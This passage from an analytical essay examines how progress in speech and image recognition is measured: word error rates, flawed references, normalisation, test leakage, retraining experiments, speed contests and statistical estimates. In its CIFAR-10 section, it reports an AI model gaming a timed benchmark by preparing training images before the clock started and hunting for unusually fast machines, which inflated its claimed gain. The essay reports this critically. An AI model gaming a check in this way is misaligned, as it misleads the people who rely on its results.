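Speech recognition has a less tidy measure. The word error rate compares a system's transcript with a reference transcript:

word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words in the reference

If the reference has ten words and the system gets one wrong, leaves one out and adds one, the word error rate is 30%. Inserted words count only in the numerator, so the rate can exceed 100%. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which an entirely correct transcript has a rate of 500%. The speaker lists five numbers, which the reference spells out and the system writes in digits, and the scoring software merges the five in the reference into one. Because the rate has no upper limit, log-odds make little sense here, and the logarithm of the rate is the better scale.

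When someone reads a text aloud, the text can serve as the reference. Conversation has no script, so the only standard of correctness is what human listeners wrote down, as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out. Human listeners disagree, and most of the evidence comes from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers, and CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives. A test set from 2000 includes both.

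*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reports how Microsoft measured human performance on this test. The company sent the recordings through its ordinary transcription service, where one person typed a transcript and a second corrected it. The error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Saon, Kurata and colleagues repeated the measurement more carefully for IBM in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). Three transcribers, chosen for their past work, listened to each recording three or four times, and a fourth checked the results. The best transcriber had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome.

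IBM's system, with error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, made fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers on both sets but more than IBM's best transcriber. Whether a machine had reached human level therefore depended on how carefully the humans transcribed. On CallHome, most of the difference between the two companies' transcribers came from words that Microsoft's had left out.

The references contain mistakes too. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, hired a linguist to check the Switchboard transcripts against the recordings, and then rescored existing systems. Most of the corrections undid the work of a script that had expanded every contraction, so that "I'm" always became "I am" whatever the speaker had said. Faria and colleagues also changed the scoring rules, for example to stop penalising systems that leave out "uh-huh".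 These are the word error rates of four systems, in percent:

| Scoring | Baseline | Amazon | Microsoft | IBM research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts and rules | 10.18 | 8.25 | 8.62 | 4.63 |
| Original transcripts, later official rules | 9.92 | 8.05 | 7.95 | 4.39 |
| Corrected transcripts | 8.15 | 5.65 | 6.08 | 2.72 |
| Corrected transcripts, all rule changes | 6.43 | 5.01 | 4.50 | 2.30 |

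The IBM system's error rate falls by half down the table, although its output never changes. Amazon and Microsoft change places three times. IBM had an advantage over these two commercial services because its system received the recordings already cut into utterances. The corrections also help the best system most. The baseline makes 2.2 times as many errors as the best system under the original scoring and 2.8 times as many under the new one, so mistakes in the references had made the progress look smaller than it was.

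### Spelling, numbers and punctuation

Before counting errors, testers run both transcripts through a normaliser, a program that removes irrelevant differences such as capitalisation and punctuation. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) reports an average error rate across its recordings of 21.83% without normalisation, 11.29% after converting everything to lower case and removing punctuation, and 10.16% with a fuller set of rules.

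Most of those fuller rules came with Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, and many evaluations now use them. OpenAI developed the rules alongside the model, so they might favour it. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced Whisper, checks for this by comparing the rules with an independent normaliser. Relative to that normaliser, the rules had similar effects on Whisper and on other open models on most test sets. They reduced Whisper's error rate significantly more on Switchboard, CallHome and a set of newspaper texts, all of which contain many contractions or numbers.

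Kacprzak and Fraś found a similar problem with numbers. Some systems write "1984" and others write the number out in words. This difference can shift the error rate by more than two percentage points, which is often more than the gap between competing systems. In one test, they prompted Whisper to write numbers as words when transcribing English speeches from the European Parliament. The prompt seemed to lower the error rate slightly, from 8.46% to 8.38%, but only because it changed how numbers were written. When they converted the numbers in both transcripts to digits, the error rate was clearly higher with the prompt, at 8.36%, than without it, at 7.87%.

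Whisper's rules for languages other than English are simpler and can damage the text. According to *What is lost in Normalization?* (2024), the rules strip the vowel signs from Hindi, Bengali and Tamil because they treat the signs like punctuation. Words that differ only in their vowels then look identical, so a system can get credit for the wrong word.

### Read speech and real recordings

The choice of recordings makes an even larger difference. *Learning string edit distance* reports that in the summer of 1996, speech recognisers using the same technology got more than 45% of words wrong on Switchboard and fewer than 5% on read speech. Read speech is still a common test. LibriSpeech, one of the most popular collections, consists of audiobooks that volunteers recorded.

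*Streaming Speech Recognition on a Microcontroller* (2026) compares a speech recogniser compressed to run on a small chip with the original model. Both make three to five times more errors on the FLEURS and Common Voice collections than on LibriSpeech. Like LibriSpeech, FLEURS consists of people reading aloud, but many of its recordings are very quiet, and both models tend to miss the beginning of a sentence. Raising the volume reduced their error rates by 3.7 to 6.3 percentage points, so a good part of the extra errors on FLEURS came from low recording volume rather than harder speech.

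The Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the AI company Hugging Face, tries to cover more conditions. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as of March 2026, when it included 86 systems and 12 collections of recordings. A model from Cohere had the lowest average error rate on short English clips, 5.42%. On long recordings its error rate was 9.73%, and four commercial systems did better, the best with 7.32%.

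The ranking of speech systems thus depends more on the test than the ranking of image classifiers does. In the *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025), some open models beat commercial services on LibriSpeech, but a commercial service did clearly better than the open models on the developers' own industry recordings, especially those with background noise. The developers' own system came first on those recordings, so their choice of test deserves some suspicion. But *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), which tests 40 models on accented, emotional and noisy speech, also argues that the older public tests use cleaner audio than speech systems encounter in practice.

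### Training data as part of the method

A new recognition model usually differs from an old one in its training data as well as its design. For this reason, Eckersley and Nasser (2017), in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, recommend that a measure of progress name the training data as well as the task. In one of their examples, programs had by then solved a set of simple reading-comprehension questions with 10,000 training examples per question type, but not with 1,000.

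Training a speech model on data that resembles the test can improve its score without improving its accuracy on other recordings. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) describes a case on a Turkish leaderboard with five test sets. A model trained further on 997 hours of Turkish speech took first place, with an average error rate of 9.71% against 9.90%. It won on every test set that its training data covered, but it lost on a private set of noisy real-world recordings and on a set of synthetic speech, and tied on private medical recordings. Someone who measured efficiency by the five-set average would have mistaken the effect of the training data for a better method.

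Switchboard has an older version of this problem. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the test also appear in the training data, and that their models are very good at memorising speech patterns, so they also reported results on four test sets that researchers had hardly used for more than a decade.

A chess program has less chance to benefit this way. It can use a book of prepared opening moves, but Christiano's proposed test excludes such books, and the opponent's replies soon lead to positions that nobody has prepared for.

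### Test items in the training data

Leakage occurs when test items appear in the training data, and it is hard to rule out when developers keep their data secret. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) notes that the developers of large open speech models often do not fully disclose what they trained on. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee their leaderboard is free of leakage. They use several test sets partly so that a suspiciously good result on one will stand out.

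A more direct approach is to look for information in a model's output that could not have come from the audio. In *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird tested 11 open models on LibriSpeech and on VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches from the European Parliament. They found likely mistakes in the reference transcripts of 40% of the VoxPopuli clips they analysed, affecting about 3% of all words. In one clip the speaker clearly says "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcript and six of the 11 models leave out "Thank you".

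The models that showed this behaviour reproduced the mistakes 18% to 30% of the time, and those with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli did so most often. Lebryk and colleagues also silenced the numbers in some recordings. On LibriSpeech, some of the highest-scoring models still wrote the missing number about 30% to 40% of the time.

For comparison, *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) uses recordings collected after the models' training had ended, consisting of parliamentary speeches from June 2026 and audiobooks read by 14 new volunteers. For several models, both effects were weaker on the new recordings, even though the type of speech was the same.

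This doesn't prove that anyone trained on the test sets. VoxPopuli also has a training set transcribed in the same way, and a model could learn from it to leave out courtesies whenever a recording sounds like the European Parliament. A model might also have learned a missing number from the printed text of an audiobook. Either way, the scores improve without any improvement in recognition, so the explanation matters little for measuring efficiency.

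One remedy is to test systems on private recordings. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the leaderboard added secret recordings from two data companies in May 2026. The leaderboard publishes only averages over several sets, so that developers can't target a particular one. A reader commented that the two companies also sell training data to the developers of speech systems. Hugging Face agreed that caution was necessary and therefore leaves the private sets out of the main average.

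### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best systems do so well that their scores barely differ. MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits, reached this point long ago, and current methods classify 99.87% of it correctly. In the ImageNet competition, the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. The speech test LibriSpeech is close to saturation. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) claims the lowest word error rate yet on LibriSpeech's harder half, 0.18 percentage points below the previous best. That half contains about five hours of speech, or roughly 50,000 words, so the improvement amounts to about 90 fewer errors.

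Researchers then move to a harder test, and the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. A word error rate of 5% on call-centre recordings is a different achievement from 5% on LibriSpeech, and the scores alone don't show how the two relate. Eckersley and Nasser discuss the same difficulty for the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversation programs whose questions had to change every year. They suggest also giving each year's questions to the most successful programs of earlier years.

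Chess engines from different generations can be compared by having an old one play a new one. Making the same kind of comparison in recognition requires a copy of the old model that still runs. Commercial speech services change without leaving the old version available, so Faria and colleagues archived the transcripts they received in early 2022. Sometimes a working copy is not enough, because a network trained to read digits has no output for ImageNet categories such as "schnauzer". Testing a method from 1998 on ImageNet therefore means training it again from scratch.

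### When an imperfect test is good enough

A flawed test can still show which method is better if its flaws affect every method alike. If each model's measured error depends only on its true error, and a lower true error always gives a lower measured one, then two models with the same score have the same true performance. The ratio of their computing needs is therefore correct, even if the score is far from the truth. A harder set of photographs or a stricter scoring rule would not distort this ratio under that condition.

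Evidence from ImageNet suggests that the condition holds fairly well for classifiers trained on the same images, since their ranking carries over to new photographs, new labels and new tasks. But an efficiency study needs stronger evidence than a stable ranking of models with clearly different scores, because it compares two models with the same score, where even a small advantage for one decides which is ahead. In speech the condition fails more often, because systems differ in their training data, how they write numbers, and how closely they are fitted to the test.

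How much a violation matters depends on how much computing it takes to reduce errors. Suppose halving the error rate takes ten times the computing, as it did for the old method in the earlier invented example. In Faria and colleagues' table, Microsoft goes from making 4% more errors than Amazon to making 10% fewer. That shift is then equivalent to a factor of about 1.7 in computing, which would ruin a comparison between two similar systems but hardly affect a 44-fold gain, and would matter even less for a gain of several hundredfold.

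The danger is much greater on a nearly saturated test. If 3% of the reference words are wrong, as in VoxPopuli, a model that mishears 1% of words will have a measured error rate of about 4%. Halving its true error would reduce the measured rate only to 3.5%. A second model that also mishears 1% of words could reach 3.5% by reproducing a sixth of the wrong reference words, a smaller share than some current systems reproduce. If halving the true error takes ten times as much computing, the second model would appear in an efficiency study as a tenfold gain, although it recognises speech no better than the first.

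## Image recognition: retraining experiments and statistical estimates

The study by Hernandez and Brown is the nearest counterpart in image recognition to hippke's chess experiment. Image classifiers can't play matches against each other, so Hernandez and Brown trained a series of network designs on ImageNet and counted the operations each needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

They first trained AlexNet for 90 epochs with freely available code. Its final top-5 accuracy, 79.1%, became the target. (AlexNet's creators had reported 83.0%, so the target is somewhat easier to reach than the historical result.) They then trained 14 later designs with nearly the same settings and recorded how many epochs each took to reach the target. They got the figure for one more design, EfficientNet-b0 from 2019, from its developers.

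The rest is multiplication. AlexNet uses 0.77 billion operations to classify a photograph and EfficientNet-b0 uses 0.39 billion. ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs, and the backward pass triples the cost of each one:

AlexNet: 3 × (0.77 × 10^9) × (1.28 × 10^6) × 90 epochs = 2.66 × 10^17 FLOP

EfficientNet-b0: 3 × (0.39 × 10^9) × (1.28 × 10^6) × 4 epochs = 6.0 × 10^15 FLOP

The ratio is 44. (The paper's appendix gives these totals in teraflop/s-days, but the numbers only fit units of 10^15 FLOP. The ratios are the same either way.) The table shows the networks that held the efficiency record at some point:

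| Network | Year | Epochs to target | Billion FLOP per image | Total (10^15 FLOP) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266.1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61.4 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24.0 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 12.9 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 10.8 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 44 |

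A 44-fold gain in seven years means that the computation needed halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same period.

The networks saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet does 2.6 times as much arithmetic per photograph as AlexNet, but reaches the target in 8 epochs instead of 90. The ShuffleNets need 20 or more epochs, but do less than a fifth of AlexNet's arithmetic per photograph. EfficientNet-b0 needs half AlexNet's arithmetic per photograph and 22 times fewer epochs.

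Only the reduction in computing per image carries over to the trained model, so running EfficientNet-b0 takes half as much computing as running AlexNet. That understates progress in inference, because EfficientNet-b0 becomes far more accurate than AlexNet if its training continues. A fairer test looks for the network that can reach the target accuracy with the least computing per image. Hernandez and Brown, who examined this only briefly, found that after five years a ShuffleNet matched AlexNet with 18 times less computing per image, which is a halving every 15 months. At the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a network from 2015, the computing needed for inference fell by a factor of 10 in three and a half years.

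The factor of 18 is the right figure to compare with the chess results because both measure inference. Stockfish 13 needed 1/32 as much computing as Stockfish 3, released eight years earlier, so the requirement halved every 19 months. On this thin evidence, image recognition improved at least as fast as chess. hippke's factor of 100 to 1,000 is larger mainly because the engines compared are about two decades apart.

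### How much the set-up affects the result

AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and the last 0.3 points took nearly a third of its training. If its creators had stopped at 62 epochs, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain. At the target accuracy, AlexNet's learning curve is almost flat while the newer networks' curves are still steep, so a slightly different target greatly changes the compute AlexNet needs but has very little effect on the compute the newer networks need.

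The learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the parameters, matters even more. The usual schedule cuts it tenfold every 30 epochs. Accuracy jumps after each cut, so many of the newer networks first passed the target in epoch 31. Hernandez and Brown replaced these sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every network they trained except AlexNet. This often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4, although it made no meaningful difference to final accuracy. In a similar adjustment, EfficientNet-b0's developers shortened its warm-up, an initial period with a low learning rate, from five epochs to one. The normal warm-up would have outlasted the four epochs that the network needed.

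These adjustments are defensible, since the aim was to find how little compute each newer design needed to reach the target, and AlexNet's schedule is the one its creators chose. But AlexNet might also have reached the target sooner with a smoother schedule, which would lower the factor of 44.

Other choices make the gain look too small. Researchers had tuned the newer networks for final accuracy, and Hernandez and Brown did little to tune them for quick early learning. The AlexNet code also gave the parameters better starting values than the original had. Most of the newer networks were too big for such an easy target. VGG-11 and a wide version of ResNet-50 both needed more computing than AlexNet to reach it, although they were more accurate in the end. ResNet-50 shows a gain of only 2.2, but a scaled-down version was 2.1 times as efficient.

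This last result complicates the question of where the 44 came from. Part of it is simply the right choice of size. Hernandez and Brown also credit batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers passing between layers in a steady range. In an earlier study by its inventors, it had cut the training compute for another network's accuracy by a factor of 14. The other ingredients on their list are:

- residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output
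- sparser connections between layers
- architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs and keeps the best

They did not measure these contributions separately, and the 44 does not include the computing spent on searching for EfficientNet's design.

The measured rate could depend on the accuracy target, so Hernandez and Brown also tested ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9% and found a tenfold gain in four years. They give the halving time as 17 months, although a tenfold gain in four years works out at 14 or 15. Either figure is close to the 16 months for AlexNet's accuracy, a similarity that surprised them. But this check starts from a 2015 design, so it differs from the AlexNet comparison in its older methods as well as its target.

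They also gave a few figures from games. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, came about a year after its predecessor and reached the same level in Go with one-eighth of the training compute. A rerun of OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, needed one-fifth of the original's training compute a few months later. Each of these gains was largely the work of one team over a short period, so they are weak evidence about long-run rates.

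More speculatively, Hernandez and Brown multiply the 25-fold algorithmic gain up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in computing used for the largest AI experiments. The product is a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective compute", the amount of computing that 2012 methods would have needed to achieve the same results. This calculation is valid only if the gain measured at AlexNet's scale also applies to experiments that use vastly more computing.

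### Modern methods on a network from 1989

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran an experiment closer to running Stockfish 8 on a 486. He rebuilt a 9,760-parameter network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had designed in 1989 to read handwritten digits, then improved it with later methods while keeping it the same size. Training the network originally took three days on a workstation, but only 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

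The original images seem to be lost, so he made substitutes by shrinking digits from MNIST. His copy of the network misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in 1989. He then made these changes one after another:

| Added change | Passes through the training data | Digits misread |
|---|---|---|
| None (1989 methods) | 23 | 82 |
| Modern output layer and measure of error | 23 | 87 |
| Newer rule for adjusting the parameters | 23 | 72 |
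| Random shifts of the images by up to a pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Random switching-off of some units, and simpler units | 80 | 32 |

The errors fell by about 60%, with no increase in the computing needed to read a digit. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites the rerun as progress without additional computing. That is true of inference, but training took almost four times as long, equivalent to nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation.

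The extra passes alone don't explain the improvement, because Karpathy found that they hardly helped the original version. The old method seems unable to reach 32 errors however long it trains, so the gain in training compute is undefined.

He also built a tiny Vision Transformer, a newer design that cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. With about as many parameters and operations as the 1989 network, it could not match the older type of design. Large Vision Transformers are among the most accurate image classifiers, so this clearly illustrates Christiano's point that some progress is adaptation to bigger machines. Karpathy says that several other advances behind the factor of 44, such as residual connections and batch normalisation, also matter mostly in much larger networks. After the changes in the table, he was running out of easy improvements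 and thought that further gains would probably require a bigger network and therefore a better computer.

### Contests for speed and cost

Operation counts don't show how long training takes or what it costs. From 2017 to 2020, Stanford University's DAWN project ran a contest called DAWNBench that measured both. Its main measure, *time to accuracy*, is the time a system needs to train a model to a set accuracy on images the model has not seen. According to *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018), the measure combines speed and accuracy because earlier comparisons often reported only how fast a system processed images, and some tricks that raise this speed make the model less accurate.

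The target for ImageNet was 93% top-5 accuracy. According to Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, the organisers' first attempt took over ten days. Within months, an entry using half of one of Google's large clusters of AI chips took 30 minutes, which was 477 times faster. Later entries took under three minutes. The lowest cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184.

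Most of this fall in cost came from better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware, rather than from algorithms that need fewer operations. For almost the same target, Hernandez and Brown found only a tenfold reduction in FLOP over four years. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) examined the best entry in another DAWNBench contest and found that it needed several kinds of improvement at once. For example, low-precision arithmetic speeds up training only if both the chip and the software support it.

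But hardware alone did not decide the contest. fast.ai's *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018) describes how the group's entry, which used a single machine, beat an Intel entry that used a cluster of 128. Stanford DAWN also found that spreading training over more machines often speeds it up much less than proportionally.

Stanford DAWN closed DAWNBench in March 2020 in favour of MLPerf, an industry benchmark it had helped to create. MLPerf Training also measures the time to reach a fixed target, but its main division prescribes the network and training method so that the results can be used to compare computers. It therefore tracks progress in hardware and system software better than progress in algorithms.

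One of the DAWNBench contests has continued informally. Its target is 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, converts earlier records into seconds on one Nvidia A100, a graphics processor from 2020. The last entries in the table come from later sources.

| Program | Seconds on one A100 |
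|---|---|
| Last DAWNBench winner | about 32 |
| David Page, 2019 | about 10.4 |
| "tysam-code", 2023 | 6.3 |
| Jordan, 2024 | 3.29 |
| Jordan, later version | 2.59 |
| Hiverge | 1.98 |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 1.83 |

The DAWNBench winner ran a modified version of Page's program on eight processors. It finished in 10 seconds instead of 26 but used about three times as much total processor time, which shows that the fastest entry in a contest is not always the most efficient. Since Page's program, the record has improved by a factor of 5.7 in about seven years, halving roughly every 33 months. That is half the speed of the ImageNet trend, although fewer people have worked on CIFAR-10 records, and Page's program was already highly optimised.

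Much of the speedup in Jordan's program comes from a method used in the earlier records, which calculates the filters of the first layer directly from the training images instead of learning them. Adding it to a basic version cut training from 45 epochs to 21, and smaller changes brought it down to 9.9. For most of these smaller changes, adding one to the slower version saved about as many epochs as removing it from the finished version added back. Saving three epochs is a gain of a factor of 1.17 if training drops from 21 epochs to 18, but 1.3 if it drops from 13 to 10. The gain from a single technique therefore depends on which others are already in use, and multiplying gains measured separately can give the wrong total.

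Some savings in time leave the number of operations unchanged. Jordan gained 14% by compiling the program, which makes the processor work more efficiently but performs the same mathematics. Other savings shorten training but increase the computing needed for inference. The program examines six slightly different views of each test image and averages the results, which takes about six times as much computing per image. Without this averaging, its accuracy is 93.2%.

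A table in Jordan's *cifar10-airbench* gives training time and operations for a higher accuracy target. A later program reaches 96% accuracy in 27.3 seconds with 3.1 × 10^15 FLOP. Standard training of a small ResNet takes seven minutes and 32.3 × 10^15 FLOP, so the gain is a factor of about 10 in operations and 15 in time.

Jordan's 2024 paper also reports that reaching 94% accuracy takes 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP, 95% takes 1.4 × 10^15 and 96% takes 7.2 × 10^15. Cutting the errors by a third, from 6% to 4%, therefore takes 20 times the computing. If that pattern continued, halving them would take about 150 times, far more than the factor of ten in the earlier invented examples. Near 94%, a difference of 0.1 percentage points in accuracy corresponds to about 13% of the computing. A single run typically differs from the average by more than 0.1 points, so record attempts have to report an average over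 many runs.

In 2026, Fulcrum, which is developing a benchmark for AI research, gave the problem to three AI models and reported the results in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut the record from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds by starting with shrunken images and switching to full size later. This technique is standard in ImageNet contests, but no published CIFAR-10 record had used it. The apparent improvement during the experiment was 22%, but an audit reduced this to 7.6%. The rest came from things like preparing the training images before the clock started and looking for unusually fast machines. Counting operations would remove the effect of a faster machine, but a count that covered only the timed part of the program would still miss the preparation.

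### A statistical estimate from published results

Retraining old networks takes time, and the result depends on the training settings. Erdil and Besiroglu instead analysed the accuracies that researchers had published for their own models. They extended an existing collection of 124 ImageNet models. They took at most three models from any paper and left out re-implementations of older models because they considered those results unreliable. They also excluded designs found by architecture search, so their estimate does not include EfficientNet, the network behind the factor of 44.

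Few papers report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it. Where possible, they calculated the number of operations from the network's design and the length of its training. Otherwise, they multiplied the training time by the processors' peak speed and by the share of that speed used, often assumed to be 30%.

They then fitted an equation in which accuracy depends on computing, data and the year of publication:

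P = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

P is the top-1 accuracy. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, along the same S-shaped curve that turns Elo differences into expected scores. C stands for the effective computing budget and D for the effective data budget, both on a logarithmic scale. Because the equation multiplies the two factors, a shortage of either holds accuracy down, and extra computing can't fully make up for too little data. The actual equation also includes random noise. With the fitted values, the budgets are:

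C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

Compute and data are multiples of the amounts used for AlexNet. For AlexNet, the year is 2012 and both logarithms are zero, so the equation predicts an accuracy of σ(0.889) × σ(1.783), or about 61%.

In the equation for C, a year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159, and doubling the compute adds 0.154 × 0.693, or 0.107. Algorithmic progress therefore has the same effect as doubling the compute every 0.107 / 0.159 years, or about eight months. To estimate the uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation on many random resamples of their data. The average doubling time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months.

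This interval is very wide. Over seven years, a doubling every 8.95 months gives a gain of about 670, while the slow end of the interval gives 10 and the fast end gives 13 million. The central estimate falls within hippke's range of 100 to 1,000, but I would not read much into that, because the estimate measures training compute and the data are compatible with much smaller gains.

The equation also assumes that a year of progress always adds the same amount to C, whatever the compute. This means every new method is assumed to be like method P in the earlier example, whose advantage is the same at every scale. If newer designs work better mainly on bigger machines, as Karpathy's experience with the Vision Transformer suggests, the equation gives only an average of their advantage across scales.

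Erdil and Besiroglu also asked how much of the improvement in accuracy came from each source, which depends on the order in which the sources are counted. Suppose a model from 2020 uses the same data as AlexNet and 1,000 times the compute. The fitted equation gives it an accuracy of 84.0%, compared with AlexNet's 60.7%. If the algorithms improve first, they add 17.7 points and the compute then adds 5.7. If the compute grows first, it adds 14.3 points and the algorithms then add 9.1. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, averages each source's contribution over all possible orders, which gives 13.4 points for algorithms and 10.0 for compute.

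Applied to pairs of real models, the method gives these shares:

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet to ViT-e, a very large Vision Transformer | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

In *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), a summary of the study, Erdil and Besiroglu attribute about 45% of the overall improvement to algorithms, 45% to compute and 10% to data. Algorithms contributed most in the early years, and compute and data became more important later. The results barely change when performance is measured in log-odds instead of accuracy. Most of the algorithmic contribution came from using compute more efficiently rather than data, though the estimate for data efficiency is so uncertain that it could have fallen.

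### The effect of the target score

Hernandez and Brown found a halving every 16 months, and Erdil and Besiroglu one about every nine. The second pair of authors put the difference down partly to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target, which old methods can reach with only a moderate amount of extra computing. They used their equation to calculate how fast the computing needed for different accuracies has fallen:

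| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

From the easiest target to the hardest, the halving time falls by more than a factor of ten, and nearly all of the fall happens above 80%. This is because the equation puts a ceiling, σ(D), on accuracy. For a method from 2012 trained on AlexNet's data, σ(D) is 0.856, so its predicted accuracy can't exceed 85.6%, let alone reach 88%, with any amount of computing. As algorithms use data better, the ceiling slowly rises. Just after it passes the target, the computing needed drops from infinite to huge, then keeps falling very fast. A halving every three weeks is therefore the rate just after a target becomes reachable, not a lasting rate of progress.

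The table is strong evidence that the accuracy target affects the halving time, but the target does not explain the gap between 16 months and nine. Erdil and Besiroglu put AlexNet's top-1 accuracy at about 63%. (The main text of their paper has 36.7%, which seems to be AlexNet's error rate.) At 60%, their equation gives a halving time of 7.72 months, but it should give one near 16 if the easy target were the cause.

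Another explanation they offer is that re-implementations benefit from better software, such as libraries that make graphics processors run faster. Faster libraries would not hide progress in Hernandez and Brown's comparison, even though the retrained AlexNet would benefit from them too, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library does not reduce the number of operations. Software could matter more in the statistical study. When Erdil and Besiroglu estimated compute from training time, they assumed that the processors ran at 30% of their peak speed, so better use of the processors would look like algorithmic progress.

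The remaining explanations are differences in model selection, differences in training settings, and statistical error. Statistical error alone may be enough, because the interval from 4 to 25 months includes 16, as Erdil and Besiroglu note. The experiment measures something narrower than the statistical study but with far less noise, so I would put more weight on its estimate of 16 months for targets near AlexNet's accuracy. The gain is probably larger for harder targets, but neither study establishes how much larger.

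### When the old method cannot reach the target

AlexNet was a great advance, but it has a gain of 1 in Hernandez and Brown's table because they used it as the starting point. No earlier program had reached its accuracy on ImageNet, so they had no earlier amount of computing to compare with. They argue that the omitted gain is probably larger than all the gains they measured. The methods that first achieve something new may have cut the computing required from an impossible amount to a feasible one, and the comparison begins only afterwards. OpenAI compares the first achievement and the later efficiency gains to the "tick-tock" pattern in chip-making, where a company introduces a new technology at great expense and then refines it.

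Hernandez and Brown give the example of DQN, an early program that learned to play Atari games. They think that scaling it up to play Go at the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players, could easily have taken at least 1,000 times as much computing as AlphaGo used. They suggest that new capabilities in general might represent a further 100-fold gain or more. These numbers are guesses. For some old methods, the calculation would give an astronomical factor with little meaning, and they recommend looking at the whole scaling curve in such cases.

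I find the basic argument convincing, and the history of CIFAR-10 supports it. In 2011, the best program reached 80.5% accuracy, and its training took 26 times as many operations as Jordan's program needs to reach 94%. The efficiency gain at 80.5% must therefore be more than 26-fold, because Jordan's program could stop training much earlier if it only had to reach that score. We don't know how many operations the methods of 2011 would have needed to reach 94%, or whether they could have reached it at all.

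However, the argument does not justify multiplying every estimate by 100. Where the gain is undefined, a large number describes it no better than a small one. How much existing hardware could do with better software depends more on the computing resources the new method needs than on its gain over the old one. It is enough to know that a better method can run on that hardware, even if nobody can measure the gain.

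An old chess engine plays better when it has more time, so it can usually reach the target used to compare it with a newer engine. A trained image classifier does not improve with more time, apart from small gains from averaging several views of an image. Retraining the old design for longer or at a larger size helps only as far as the data and the design allow. Retraining experiments therefore have to use targets that the old method could reach, where the measured gains are smallest.

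## Speech recognition: error-rate histories and scaling curves

No published study appears to have measured efficiency gains in speech recognition the way Hernandez and Brown did for images, by retraining successive systems to the same error rate and counting the operations each needed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reviews earlier measurements of algorithmic progress in machine learning and lists work on image recognition and on programs that learn games and simulated physical tasks, but none on speech. The available evidence for speech is a long record of error rates, a few scaling curves, and a benchmark that holds everything fixed except the training algorithm.

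### The record of error rates

The machine learning chapter of Grace's 2013 report reproduces the results of speech recognition tests run by NIST, the US standards institute. She summarizes progress in many areas of machine learning as "steeply diminishing" in percentage accuracy. For speech, she cites the researcher Roger K. Moore, who argued in 2012 that error rates for conversation were approaching a floor between 20% and 50%. The computer scientist Ernest Davis described a similar pattern in language processing, in which an almost trivial program does fairly well, moderate work improves it notably, and after that even huge amounts of data and tuning add little.

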